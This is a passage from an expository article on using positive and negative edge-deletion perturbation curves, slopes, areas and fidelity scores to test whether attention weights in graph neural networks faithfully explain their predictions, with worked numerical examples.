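# Positive and negative perturbation curves as a test of attention explanations in graph models

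## Attention weights in graph models, and what faithfulness means

Positive and negative perturbation curves test one way of explaining graph neural networks, which are machine-learning models that make predictions from networks such as molecules or citation records. Some of these models give every connection an attention weight, and people often read a large weight as a sign that the model relies on that connection. To test this reading, a researcher deletes connections from the largest weight down, then restores the network and deletes them from the smallest weight up, counting at each stage how many of the model's predictions stay the same. If the reading is right, deleting the largest weights first should change many more predictions than deleting the smallest first.

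### Graphs and the predictions made from them

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that join pairs of them. In a citation graph, the nodes are papers and the edges are citations; in a molecule, they are atoms and bonds. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, use the common convention that an edge runs from a node j to a node i, which makes j a neighbour of i. An undirected link counts as two edges, one in each direction. Each node starts with a list of numbers called its features. In Cora, a widely used citation dataset, a paper's features record which words occur in its abstract.

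In node classification, the model labels each node. Cora has 2,708 papers on seven research topics; training usually uses the topics of only 140 papers, and the model has to infer the others from words and citations. In graph classification, the model gives one label to a whole graph. The MUTAG dataset holds 4,337 molecules, each labeled for its mutagenic effect on a bacterium. A graph classifier ends with a readout, which pools the vectors of all the nodes into one vector for the graph. Every bond in a molecule can therefore affect the molecule's predicted label, whereas a citation far from a given paper in Cora cannot affect that paper's predicted topic if the model passes information only a step or two.

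### One layer of a graph attention network

In each layer of a graph neural network, every node collects messages from its neighbours and uses them to update its vector, $h_i$, which begins as the node's features. An older design, the graph convolutional network (GCN), fixes the weight of each message in advance, using only the number of neighbours each of the two nodes has. The graph attention network (GAT), introduced in 2017, learns how much each message counts. *Understand Graph Attention Network*, a tutorial by Zhang, Li and colleagues for the software library DGL, breaks the GAT layer into four steps.

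The layer first multiplies every node's vector by a learned matrix $W$. The result is the message that the node can pass on:

$$z_j = W h_j$$

It then computes an attention score for the edge from j to i:

$$e_{ij} = \text{LeakyReLU}\left(a^{\top}[z_i \,\|\, z_j]\right)$$

The double bar joins the two vectors end to end, and the learned vector $a$ turns the joined vector into a single number. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers alone and shrinks negative ones. Next, a softmax over the neighbours of node i, written $\mathcal{N}_i$, turns the scores into attention weights:

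$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k \in \mathcal{N}_i} \exp(e_{ik})}$$

These weights are all positive, and at any one node they sum to 1. Finally the layer adds up the messages, each multiplied by its weight, and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$:

$$h_i' = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \alpha_{ij} z_j\Big)$$

Suppose node i has three neighbours, A, B and C, with attention scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three scores would leave the weights unchanged, because the weights depend only on the differences between scores. A difference of one point always makes one weight about 2.7 times the other.

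Now suppose the message from A is 1, the message from B is 4 and the message from C is 10. The three terms in the weighted sum are then about 0.67, 0.98 and 0.90. C adds more to the result than A does, even though it has by far the smallest weight. The layer multiplies each message by its attention weight, so the message's effect depends on both its weight and its content. Even in a toy layer, ranking messages by weight can therefore give a different order from ranking them by importance.

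How much the weights vary depends on the data. Zhang and colleagues measured how concentrated the weights were at each node. On Cora, a trained GAT gave all of a paper's neighbours nearly equal weight, and GAT's published accuracy there is only slightly higher than GCN's (83.0% against 81.4%). On a dataset of protein interactions in human tissues, the weights were concentrated, more so in later layers, and GAT scored 0.975 against GCN's 0.509 on a scale from 0 to 1. Where the weights are nearly equal, the "highest" edges barely differ from the "lowest", so that difference is a weak basis for an explanation.

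The original GAT has a further limit. Brody and colleagues proved that each of its attention heads ranks candidate neighbours in the same order for every receiving node. Their variant, GATv2, removes this limit by changing the order of operations.

### Heads, stacked layers and routes around attention

A GAT layer usually runs several copies of this computation, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own $W$ and $a$, and so its own attention weights. The layer then concatenates or averages the heads' outputs. Models can also stack layers, so that after two layers a node's vector reflects its neighbours' neighbours as well as its neighbours. The Cora model in the DGL tutorial has two heads in its first layer and one in its second, so every edge has three attention weights. Giving an edge a single weight therefore requires choosing how to reduce these three to one.

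GAT layers also include self-loops, edges from each node to itself, so that a node's own message is part of the average. In the example above, a self-loop with a score of 1 would take a fifth of the total and lower A's weight from 0.67 to 0.53, though nothing about A has changed. Self-loops also let an edge affect the same prediction in more than one way. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2024) draws the computation of a two-layer GAT as a tree with the target node at its root. An edge leading into the target appears twice in that tree, once carrying a message in the second layer and once carrying a message in the first layer that the target's self-loop then passes on.

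A skip connection is a different kind of route. It adds the node's old vector to the result of the attention step, so the layer computes something like

$$h_i' = \text{FFN}\Big(h_i + \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij} z_j\Big)$$

where FFN is a small neural network applied to each node separately. The term $h_i$ has no attention weight. A model with skip connections could classify papers almost entirely by their own words, ignoring citations, and its attention weights would still sum to 1 at every node. The weights divide up the incoming messages. They give no measure of how much the incoming messages matter altogether, which is one reason for looking at predictions as well.

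Attention depends less on the graph's structure in graph transformers than in GATs. A GAT node attends only to its neighbours, so the softmax and the weighted sum run over $\mathcal{N}_i$, whereas in a graph transformer they can run over all the nodes. Some designs, of which Graphormer is the best known, use the graph to raise the scores of pairs of nodes that are close together. Many graph transformers run a global attention channel in parallel with an ordinary local one, as *Probing Graph Neural Network Activation Patterns Through Graph Topology* (2026) describes.

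In *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) trained models ranging from fixed local weights to unrestricted global attention on seven node-classification datasets. The unrestricted models learned attention patterns that tended not to correlate with the input graph. They did worse than local models on Cora, where linked papers usually share a topic, and better on three sets of university web pages, where linked pages usually do not. This complicates deletion tests, because a large attention weight may fall on a pair of nodes with no edge to delete, and two nodes may still be able to exchange messages after the edge between them is deleted.

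### How attention weights came to serve as explanations

Most methods for explaining a neural network need a second procedure on top of the model, such as computing gradients or training a mask over the input. An attention model already produces its attention weights with every prediction. They are also easy to draw, with one number per edge, and the model uses them directly in its computation.

Researchers have read attention weights as explanations for about as long as attention-based graph models have existed. *Attention-based Graph Neural Network for Semi-supervised Learning* (2018) treated the attention from one node to another as a sign of how relevant the first was to classifying the second. Applied work still uses the weights in much the same way. *AI-powered IC50 prediction for p53 inhibitors drug-target interaction* colours a molecule's bonds by attention weight and treats the brighter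 ones as having more influence on the drug's predicted potency. *Forecasting Equity Correlations with Hybrid Transformer Graph Neural Network* (2026), which models stock correlations, states that interpretability arises "directly from the attention mechanism", but adds that the weights do not imply causality.

Papers on dedicated explanation methods also used attention as a baseline. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) introduced *GNNExplainer*, which searches for a small subgraph on which the model's prediction depends. For comparison, they trained a GAT and scored each edge by its average attention weight across all layers, noting that it was not obvious which layer's weights to use. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020) used the same average. Ying and colleagues also objected in principle to using attention as an explanation, because an edge may be essential for labelling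 one node and irrelevant for another, yet has the same attention weight in both cases.

GNNExplainer outperformed the other methods by 17.1% on average in those experiments. This is weaker evidence against attention than it appears, because the GAT was a separate model trained only for the baseline, so the comparison mixes differences between explanations with differences between models. Averaging the attention weights across layers is also a crude way to summarize them. Shin and colleagues argue that the average understates what the weights contain, and that graph research never had a debate as thorough as the one about attention in language models that began in 2019.

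### Faithfulness, plausibility and planted answers

Whether attention explains a model depends on what an explanation should get right. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two standards that researchers often conflate. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. An explanation that ranks edges is faithful if the output depends on the edges it ranks highest.

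An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and the reverse is also possible. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that is wrong about the model but sounds right, so the judge has no reason to doubt it. They conclude that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, since a person who could already tell how the model worked would not need the explanation.

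By that standard, some early support for graph attention was about plausibility. The 2018 paper sorted edges by a relevance score derived from attention, took the top 100 and the bottom 100, and reported how many in each group joined nodes of the same class. A high share in the top group makes the weights plausible, because people would expect to infer a paper's topic from neighbours on the same topic. The check doesn't test whether the model's output depends on those edges, so the model might give them large weights and reach the same answer without them.

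A third standard is accuracy against a planted ground truth. Researchers build a synthetic graph in which they know what determines the labels. In BA-Shapes, which Ying and colleagues introduced, 80 five-node "houses" are attached to a random base graph of 300 nodes, and a node's class depends on whether it is at the top, middle or bottom of a house or outside one. The house edges count as the correct explanation, so an explanation scores well if it ranks them above the other edges. Some papers, including *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026), also call this plausibility, so the word's meaning varies between papers.

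Planted answers describe how the researchers made the labels, but a trained model may have found another way to predict them. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for graph explanations, raises this problem in general terms. In *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021), the model could classify several types of node correctly from just a square or a triangle within the planted house, with about as much certainty as from the whole house. An explanation that highlights only the triangle would score lower against the planted answer, even when it correctly shows what the model used.

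Low scores are ambiguous in the same way. In *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions*, a standard gradient-based explainer scored 0.88 on one synthetic dataset and 0.22 on another, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. From the 0.22 alone, we can't tell whether the explainer was wrong about the model or the model had learned a pattern that nobody deliberately put in the data.

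The meaning of "faithful" also varies. *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) showed that small changes to a graph, such as one extra node, can change the order of a GAT's largest attention weights. It defines a faithful replacement for the original attention as one that stays stable under such changes, gives nearly the same predictions, and keeps nearly the same top-ranked neighbours. Stability is useful, but the last condition takes the original ranking as the standard, so meeting it cannot show that the ranking was right.

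A more direct approach is to change the input and watch the output. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this as erasure, where removing the parts identified as most relevant should change the decision and removing the least relevant parts should not. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) makes a similar distinction for graphs, in which an explanation is necessary to the extent that disturbing it changes the prediction, and sufficient to the extent that disturbing everything else leaves the prediction unchanged. Both are matters of degree, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that no explanation of a complex model will be perfectly faithful and that the useful thing to know is how faithful it is.

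*Interpretable Network-Level Biomarker Discovery for Alzheimer's Stage Assessment*, a study of brain-activity graphs, treats attention weights averaged over heads only as preliminary indicators and checks them by deleting the top-ranked 10% of edges. A drop in performance after this deletion is hard to interpret by itself, because deleting any 10% of the edges might do as much harm. It is more informative to test whether the model's predictions depend more on its high-weight edges than on its low-weight ones.

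## Running the test and scoring the two curves

An edge ranking orders a graph's edges by importance, here from the largest attention weight to the smallest. Positive perturbation deletes edges from the top of the ranking down, and negative perturbation deletes them from the bottom up. "Positive" refers only to where deletion starts, since a high-ranked edge may push the model towards its prediction or away from it. During deletion, the researcher tracks the removal fraction r, the share of edges deleted so far, and retention, the share of a fixed set of predictions that stay unchanged. Plotting retention against r gives one curve for each direction.

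A faithful ranking should produce a positive curve that falls steeply and a negative curve that stays nearly flat.

### Why one curve is not enough

Suppose deleting the top 20% of edges cuts retention to 0.5. In a fragile model, whose predictions change after almost any damage to the graph, deleting any other 20% might cut retention as much. The negative curve shows whether this happened. If deleting the bottom 20% leaves retention at 0.95, the top edges matter much more than the bottom ones. If it also cuts retention to 0.5, the ranking does not indicate which edges the model uses.

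A flat negative curve is just as ambiguous by itself. A model that barely uses a paper's citations will keep its predictions no matter which citations are deleted. Two flat curves are therefore weak evidence for or against the ranking, because no order of deletion would have made much difference. A flat positive curve with a steep negative one suggests that the ranking is nearly reversed.

A single curve per method is still enough to compare two explanation methods that rank the edges of the same model. Any fragility in the model affects both rankings equally, so the method with the steeper positive curve has done better at finding edges that matter. Its ranking may still be poor, and the comparison isn't valid if the two rankings come from different models.

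### From image regions to edges

The test began with images. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, wanted an objective way to judge heatmaps, which score each part of an image by its importance to a classifier. They took the regions of an image in order of relevance, replaced the pixels of one region after another with random values, and watched the classifier's score for its predicted class. Each region was a square of 9 by 9 pixels, and they stopped after 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image. To summarize the fall they used the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

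$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

Here $f(x^{(0)})$ is the classifier's score for the intact image, $f(x^{(k)})$ is its score after k regions have been replaced, L is the total number of regions replaced, and the angle brackets denote an average over all images. A steeper fall in the score gives a larger AOPC.

Samek and colleagues deleted regions in one direction only, because they cared about the highly relevant regions, not the order of the rest. To guard against fragility, they scored a random order of regions in the same way. On one of their three datasets, heatmaps built from the classifier's gradients did worse than the random order.

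Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, ran both tests on a vision transformer, a model that cuts an image into patches and applies attention between them. They first used the trained network to compute a relevance map for every image in the ImageNet validation set, which has 50,000 images in 1,000 classes. They then masked each image's pixels step by step, from most to least relevant in the positive test and from least to most relevant in the negative test, and measured the network's accuracy at each step. They expected accuracy to drop steeply in the positive test and hold up in the negative test. Their score was the area under each accuracy curve between 10% and 90% of pixels masked, so a good map has a small area in the positive test and a large one in the negative test.

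Their results show why a single curve can mislead. Attention weights taken straight from one layer had a positive area of 24.0 and a negative area of 45.6, against 17.0 and 54.2 for their own method, which combines attention with gradients and other information. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the output score back through the network, had areas of 41.9 and 43.5, so it hardly mattered which end the masking started from. LRP looked slightly better than a gradient method called GradCAM on the negative test, with 43.5 against 41.5, but was clearly worse on the positive test, with 41.9 against 34.1. LRP had been the best of the three methods that Samek and colleagues tested on a different kind of network, so a method's good score applies only to the model it was tested on.

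The same three researchers extended the test to models that answer questions about pictures, in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021). They removed pieces of the image and pieces of the question in separate runs. Accuracy never reached zero, even after they removed the whole image or the whole question, because the model could still guess from the other input. Graph models have a similar floor, because a node that has lost all its edges may still have its own features. If those features are informative, removing edges will leave many predictions unchanged, even when the edges are ranked perfectly.

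Hu and colleagues applied the two-directional test to attention weights on graphs in a 2025 paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. When the test is applied to images, each image has its own heatmap, and masking one image does not affect the prediction for another. In node classification, thousands of nodes share one graph, so deleting a single edge can affect several predictions. One value of r also covers the whole graph, even though some nodes may have lost most of their edges and others none.

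Researchers still use the test on transformers, with variations. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) ranks image regions by combining attention across layers, then tracks the model's confidence as regions are removed, both highest-ranked first and lowest-ranked first. In *TensorLens* (2026), Atad, Zimerman and colleagues mask only the highest-ranked inputs, up to 30% of the total, and mostly measure how far the model's internal representation moves. Because they compare several rankings for the same model, one direction is enough to order those rankings from best to worst.

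A third application from 2026 produced a negative curve that rose before it fell. Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, attached a picture of a zebra to each of 5,000 ImageNet images and explained the original image's class. Their method can give a region negative relevance, so it ranked the zebra at the bottom. Masking from the bottom therefore removed the main distraction first, and the model recognized the original class more often than with no masking.

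Attention weights are always positive, so their sign can't distinguish edges that count against the prediction from edges that have no effect on it. Deleting an edge that counts against the prediction can raise confidence under negative perturbation if its weight is small, or under positive perturbation if its weight is large.

Cui and colleagues call perturbation tests a crude indicator. The older method in their comparison gave some relevance to the background and the zebra, but as long as these ranked below the target, the positive test could not detect the error. The curves depend only on the order of the ranking, so they cannot show that an edge with a weight of 0.40 matters twice as much as one with a weight of 0.20.

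### The procedure on a graph

For node classification, the test that Hu and colleagues describe comes down to five steps:

1. Train the model and freeze its parameters. Switch off dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network.
2. Run the model on the intact graph and fix the base set, which is the set of nodes whose predictions will count. Hu and colleagues use the nodes that the model classifies correctly.
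3. Rank the edges by their attention weights on the intact graph.
4. Delete the top-ranked edges at r = 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, running the frozen model each time. Restore the graph and do the same from the bottom of the ranking.
5. At each value of r, record the retention of the base set.

Several of these steps prevent specific mistakes. Retraining the model on the damaged graph would produce a different model, which might have learned to predict without the missing edges. Choosing a new base set at each value of r would change the denominator along the curve. The weights of the remaining edges can change after each deletion, so ranking the edges again each time would test a series of explanations instead of the one a person would see for the intact graph.

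Hu and colleagues train with a dropout rate of 0.6 on the attention weights. If dropout stayed on during the test, some predictions would change even with no edges deleted. Retention at r = 0 should be exactly 1 in both directions, so any other value means there is an error in the set-up.

Amazon-Photo, a product network used in Hu and colleagues' experiments, has 119,043 edges, so each step of 0.1 deletes about 11,900 of them. A standard GAT scored 0.82 on its 6,120 test nodes, so a base set drawn from them would contain about 5,000.

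If the test stops at r = 0.5, the two runs delete no edges in common, because the positive run deletes the top half of the edges and the negative run deletes the bottom half. Beyond 0.5, each run starts to delete edges that the other has already deleted, and the curves must meet at r = 1, where no edges remain.

Hu and colleagues write retention as

$$F^{+}_{acc}(r) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T} \mathbb{I}\left(\hat{y}_i^{\,1-M_r^{+}} = y_i\right)$$

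$$F^{-}_{acc}(r) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T} \mathbb{I}\left(\hat{y}_i^{\,1-M_r^{-}} = y_i\right)$$

T is the base set of |T| nodes. The mask $M_r^{+}$ marks the top share r of the edges, so $1-M_r^{+}$ marks the edges that remain. The model gives node i the label $\hat{y}_i$ on this reduced graph, and the correct label is $y_i$. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the two labels match and 0 otherwise. In the second formula, $M_r^{-}$ marks the bottom share r instead.

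To reduce each curve to one number, they fit a straight line through its six points and take the slope. In the usual least-squares form, with $\bar{r}$ and $\bar{F}$ as the averages of r and of retention over the six points, this is

$$F_{slope} = \frac{\sum_k (r_k - \bar{r})(F_{acc}(r_k) - \bar{F})}{\sum_k (r_k - \bar{r})^2}$$

A faithful ranking should have a steeply negative $F^{+}_{slope}$ and an $F^{-}_{slope}$ close to zero. Hu and colleagues print absolute values in their results table and underline the slopes that were originally positive. Keeping the minus signs is safer, because readers who miss the underline will mistake a rising curve, meaning the model does better as edges are removed, for a falling one.

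### One node, worked through

A small example shows what decides whether a node counts as retained. Take a one-layer model that adds up a node's weighted messages and predicts class A if the total is positive and class B if it is negative. The node has five incoming edges, with attention weights of 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. Their messages are +1, +0.5, −0.5, −1 and −1. The output is

$$0.40(1) + 0.25(0.5) + 0.20(-0.5) + 0.10(-1) + 0.05(-1) = 0.275$$

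so the model predicts class A.

Positive perturbation first deletes the edge of weight 0.40. The remaining four terms add up to −0.125, and the remaining weights add up to 0.60. Softmax then rescales these weights to add up to 1, which is the same as dividing each by 0.60. The new output is −0.125 / 0.60 = −0.208, so the prediction flips to class B.

Negative perturbation removes the edges of weight 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, in that order. The output rises from 0.275 to 0.342, then to 0.500, then to 0.525 / 0.65 = 0.808, and the prediction stays at class A. The attention weights pass the test for this node because removing the top edge alone changed the prediction, while removing the three lowest-weight edges did not. The output rose because all three low-weight edges had pushed it toward class B, much as the recognition rate rose when Cui and colleagues masked the zebra.

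If the five weights stay the same but the messages change to −0.2, −0.2, +0.5, +1 and +1, the output is 0.12 and the prediction is again class A. Deleting the top edge raises the output to 0.333 and leaves the prediction unchanged. Deleting the bottom three lowers it to −0.20 and flips the prediction. The same attention weights now rank the wrong edges highest.

Retention is the average of many such yes-or-no outcomes. A single node contributes a step to each curve, and the curves become smooth only because the predictions for different nodes change at different values of r.

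### Slope, area and the gap between the curves

Suppose the positive curve for a whole base set has retentions of 1, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 at the six values of r, and the negative curve has 1, 1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. The average of r is 0.25, and the squared distances of the six values from it add up to 0.175. For the positive curve, the numerator of the slope formula is −0.265, so the slope is −0.265 / 0.175 = −1.51. For the negative curve, the numerator is −0.08, so the slope is −0.46.

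The area under each curve is another possible summary. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.25 under the positive curve and 0.45 under the negative curve, out of a possible 0.50. Dividing by 0.50, the width of the range, gives average retentions of 0.5 and 0.9. The area between the curves is 0.20, so retention was on average 0.40 higher when the low-weight edges were removed first.

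On this pair, slope, area and gap all favour the ranking. They can disagree, however, as two more invented positive curves show:

| Curve | Retention at r = 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | Slope | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative curve from the example | 1, 1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 | −0.46 | 0.45 |
| Positive curve from the example | 1, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | −1.51 | 0.25 |
| Positive curve with an early drop | 1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | −1.00 | 0.185 |
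| Positive curve with a late drop | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | −2.57 | 0.25 |

The early-drop curve is the best result for an explanation, because deleting only the top tenth of the edges changes 70% of the predictions. Yet its slope is the shallowest of the three positive curves. The late-drop curve is a poor result for the ranking, since deleting the top fifth of the edges changes no predictions, but its slope of −2.57 is the steepest that any curve starting at 1 can have with these six points.

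This happens because the slope of a fitted line is a weighted sum of its points. With these values of r, the weights on the six retentions are −1.43, −0.86, −0.29, 0.29, 0.86 and 1.43. The weight at r = 0.1 is negative, so the more predictions survive the first deletion, the steeper the slope becomes. Slope therefore works well for roughly straight curves and poorly for curves that bend early, as the curve of a really good ranking is likely to do.

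Area correctly gives the early-drop curve the best score, but it can't distinguish the late-drop curve from the example curve, because both have an area of 0.25. Area also depends on the range tested. Chefer and colleagues measure from 10% to 90%, Hu and colleagues from 0 to 50%, and Atad and colleagues stop at 30%. Dividing by the width of the range puts the areas on one scale, but a test that runs to a higher percentage still includes more severe damage.

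The gap uses both curves, so fragility that lowers them equally cancels out. But if the model is insensitive and only a tenth of its predictions ever change, the gap cannot exceed 0.1 at any value of r, however good the ranking is. A small gap could therefore mean a poor ranking or a model that barely uses its edges, and readers need to see both curves to tell which. As a single number, the gap is better than either slope, but it should accompany the plotted curves.

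### Fidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Many papers on graph explanations report two fidelity scores instead of curves. In these papers an explanation is a set of nodes or edges, S, and not a full ranking. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, define the scores as

$$\text{Fid}^{+} = \mathbb{E}_G\left[p_c(G) - p_c(G \setminus S)\right]$$

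$$\text{Fid}^{-} = \mathbb{E}_G\left[p_c(G) - p_c(G[S])\right]$$

where c is the class that the model predicts for the intact graph G, and $p_c$ is the probability it gives that class. $G \setminus S$ is the graph without the explanation, $G[S]$ is the explanation without the rest of the graph, and $\mathbb{E}_G$ is an average over graphs. A high Fid+ means that the explanation was necessary, and a low Fid− means that it was sufficient. In their own experiments, Feng and colleagues apply these formulas to nodes: they shuffle the features of the masked nodes within the graph, leave the edges in place, and average the results over ten shuffles.

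Both scores correspond to points on the perturbation curves. Let S be the top 30% of edges. Removing S is positive perturbation at r = 0.3. Keeping only S means deleting the other 70%, which is negative perturbation at r = 0.7. In general, if S is the top share s of the edges and we count retained labels instead of probabilities, then

$$\text{Fid}^{+} = 1 - F^{+}_{acc}(s), \qquad \text{Fid}^{-} = 1 - F^{-}_{acc}(1-s)$$

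For the two example curves at s = 0.5, Fid+ is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and Fid− is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

Because of this correspondence, stopping at r = 0.5 limits what the test can show. People who use attention weights as an explanation usually look at a handful of edges, perhaps the top 10%. The positive curve at r = 0.1 tests whether those edges are necessary, but testing whether they are sufficient requires the negative curve at r = 0.9, far outside the range that Hu and colleagues use. A negative curve that stays flat up to 0.5 shows only that the top half of the edges is enough for most predictions. Claiming that a small set of edges explains a prediction requires continuing the negative run to the matching value of r.

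Research on language models uses the same two scores under other names. ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2019, scores a set of words that supposedly explains a prediction. Comprehensiveness, like Fid+, is the drop in the predicted class's probability when those words are removed. Sufficiency, like Fid−, is the drop when only those words remain. The name "sufficiency" is misleading because a low score means that the words were sufficient.

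GraphFramEx, a framework for evaluating graph explanations that Amara and colleagues introduced in 2022, combines the two fidelity scores into a characterization score:

$$\text{charact} = \frac{w_{+} + w_{-}}{\dfrac{w_{+}}{\text{Fid}^{+}} + \dfrac{w_{-}}{1 - \text{Fid}^{-}}}$$

The weights $w_{+}$ and $w_{-}$ set how much necessity and sufficiency count towards the score. If they are equal, the score is the harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−, which is low unless both are high. The example curves score 0.8 at s = 0.5. A fragile model with a Fid+ of 0.9 and a Fid− of 0.8 would score 0.33, although the ordinary average of 0.9 and 0.2 is 0.55. An insensitive model with a Fid+ of 0.1 and a Fid− of 0.05 would score 0.18.

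The score assumes that both quantities lie between 0 and 1. Label-based fidelity always does, but probability-based fidelity may not. If removing the explanation makes the model more confident, Fid+ is negative and the formula gives no meaningful result.

### Correct labels, original predictions and confidence

The curves also depend on what counts as a surviving prediction. Hu and colleagues count a prediction as surviving if it matches the correct label. Their base set contains only nodes that the model originally classified correctly, so this is the same as checking whether the prediction is unchanged. The two checks can give different results if the base set includes nodes the model got wrong.

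Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 nodes correctly. After a deletion, 60 of those 80 are still correct. Of the 20 nodes it had wrong, 10 now have the correct label, 5 keep their old wrong label and 5 have a new wrong label. Retention over the initially correct nodes is 60 / 80, or 75%. Accuracy over all the nodes falls from 80% to 70%. The share of all the nodes that keep their original prediction is 65%. Retention and the share of unchanged predictions both start at 100%, but accuracy starts at 80%.

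Faithfulness concerns what the model's output depends on, whether or not the output is right, so counting how often the model keeps its original prediction is a more direct measure than accuracy. This count also needs no labels, which is why Samek and colleagues could describe their test as fully unsupervised. Accuracy can hide changes in predictions, since in the example ten corrected mistakes offset ten of the twenty new errors. Restricting the base set to correct predictions avoids that problem but leaves the model's mistakes untested. Attention weights might be a good guide only to the correct predictions, and people often want the errors explained.

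Scores based on class labels of any kind change only when the predicted class changes. If a model's confidence in a label falls from 0.95 to 0.55, retention stays the same, but if it falls from 0.51 to 0.49 in a two-class problem, the node counts as lost. Measuring confidence instead records these as drops of 0.40 and 0.02. A confidence curve may therefore fall steadily while the retention curve stays flat, particularly when the model's initial confidence is very high.

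Scoring by confidence requires choosing whether to measure the drop in confidence or the size of the change in either direction. The AOPC formula subtracts the new score from the old one, so a rise in confidence offsets a fall. In some of their tests on language models, Atad and colleagues use the absolute difference in probability, which counts rises and falls equally.

In the first version of the five-edge node, the choice of measure changes which edges appear to matter. Applying the standard logistic function to the model's output gives a starting confidence of 0.568 in class A. Deleting the top edge lowers this to 0.448, a change of 0.120. Deleting the bottom three edges raises it to 0.692, a change of 0.123. The three low-weight edges therefore matter slightly more than the top edge when measured by absolute change, but only deleting the top edge does harm when measured by retention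 or loss of confidence.

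## Turning attention weights into a ranking of edges

The perturbation test deletes edges in ranked order, but an attention model doesn't produce a single ranking. A GAT with two layers and eight heads per layer gives every edge 16 attention weights. On Cora, which has 10,556 directed edges, that makes about 169,000 weights, which the researcher has to turn into one ranking before deleting anything. There are several reasonable ways to do this, and they can rank the same edges quite differently. A poor curve may therefore result from the ranking method and not from the attention weights.

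### Averaging over heads and layers

The most common summary is the plain average that Ying and colleagues used for their baseline. For L layers with H heads each, the average weight of the edge from j to i is

$$\bar{\alpha}_{ij} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\alpha_{ij}^{(l,h)}$$

The averaged weights at each node still sum to 1, if we count the self-loop.

Averaging attention weights over heads and layers is ambiguous when the layers have different numbers of heads, as in the DGL tutorial's Cora model, which has two heads in the first layer and one in the second. Suppose edge A has weights of 0.6 and 0.6 in the first layer and 0.1 in the second, while edge B has 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5. Averaging all three numbers gives A 0.43 and B 0.37. Averaging within each layer first, and then across the two layers, gives A 0.35 and B 0.40, which reverses their order.

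Averaging also hides differences between heads. If one head gives a node's two neighbours weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, both averages are 0.5, the same as if both heads had split their attention evenly. Taking the largest weight across heads would distinguish these cases, but it favours any edge that a single head weights heavily, even if that head's output has no effect on later layers.

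In some models, different heads rank edges differently. *When Should Graph Attention Be Sparse?* (da Costa and Modenesi, 2026) replaced softmax with a function that can set weights to exactly zero. On Roman-Empire, a graph of the words in a long encyclopedia article, 39% to 46% of the individual weights were zero, but only 0.1% to 0.3% of edges had a weight of zero in every head. An edge that one head dropped was usually still used by another, so no single head's ranking would have described the model.

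The choice of head seems to matter much less on citation graphs. Shin and colleagues took a three-layer GAT with four heads per layer, kept only one head's weights from each layer, and measured how well the resulting edge scores correlated with changes in the model's output. Across different combinations of heads on the citation graphs Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, the standard deviation of that correlation was at most 0.0003. They conclude that the heads had probably learned similar weights.

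### Using a single layer

A researcher can avoid averaging across layers by using the weights from a single layer to rank edges. The last layer is a natural candidate because its messages feed directly into the prediction. In a two-layer model, however, a node's prediction also depends on edges two steps away, which affect it only through the first layer. The last-layer weights of those edges reflect how they affect other nodes.

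Layers can also differ in how sharply they separate neighbours. Shirzad, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained four-layer graph transformers for *Even Sparser Graph Transformers*, 100 times at each of several widths, on Amazon-Photo and a smaller graph called Actor. First-layer attention was consistently the most even. Later layers were sharper and closely resembled one another, so the choice among them should matter little for the ranking, but a first-layer ranking could look quite different. They deliberately sharpened attention by gradually lowering the softmax temperature, so the difference between layers is better evidence about ordinary GATs than the overall level of sharpness is. Even that difference was measured in another kind of model.

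A small weight on a large message can contribute more than a large weight on a small one. To address this, Shirzad and colleagues also rescaled all the messages in a layer to the same length, with one learned scale for the whole layer, and found that this made the weights more meaningful without hurting accuracy. For an already trained model, the equivalent would be to rank edges by weight times message length. That might well give better curves, but it would test a different explanation from the attention weights people usually look at.

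### What to do with self-loops

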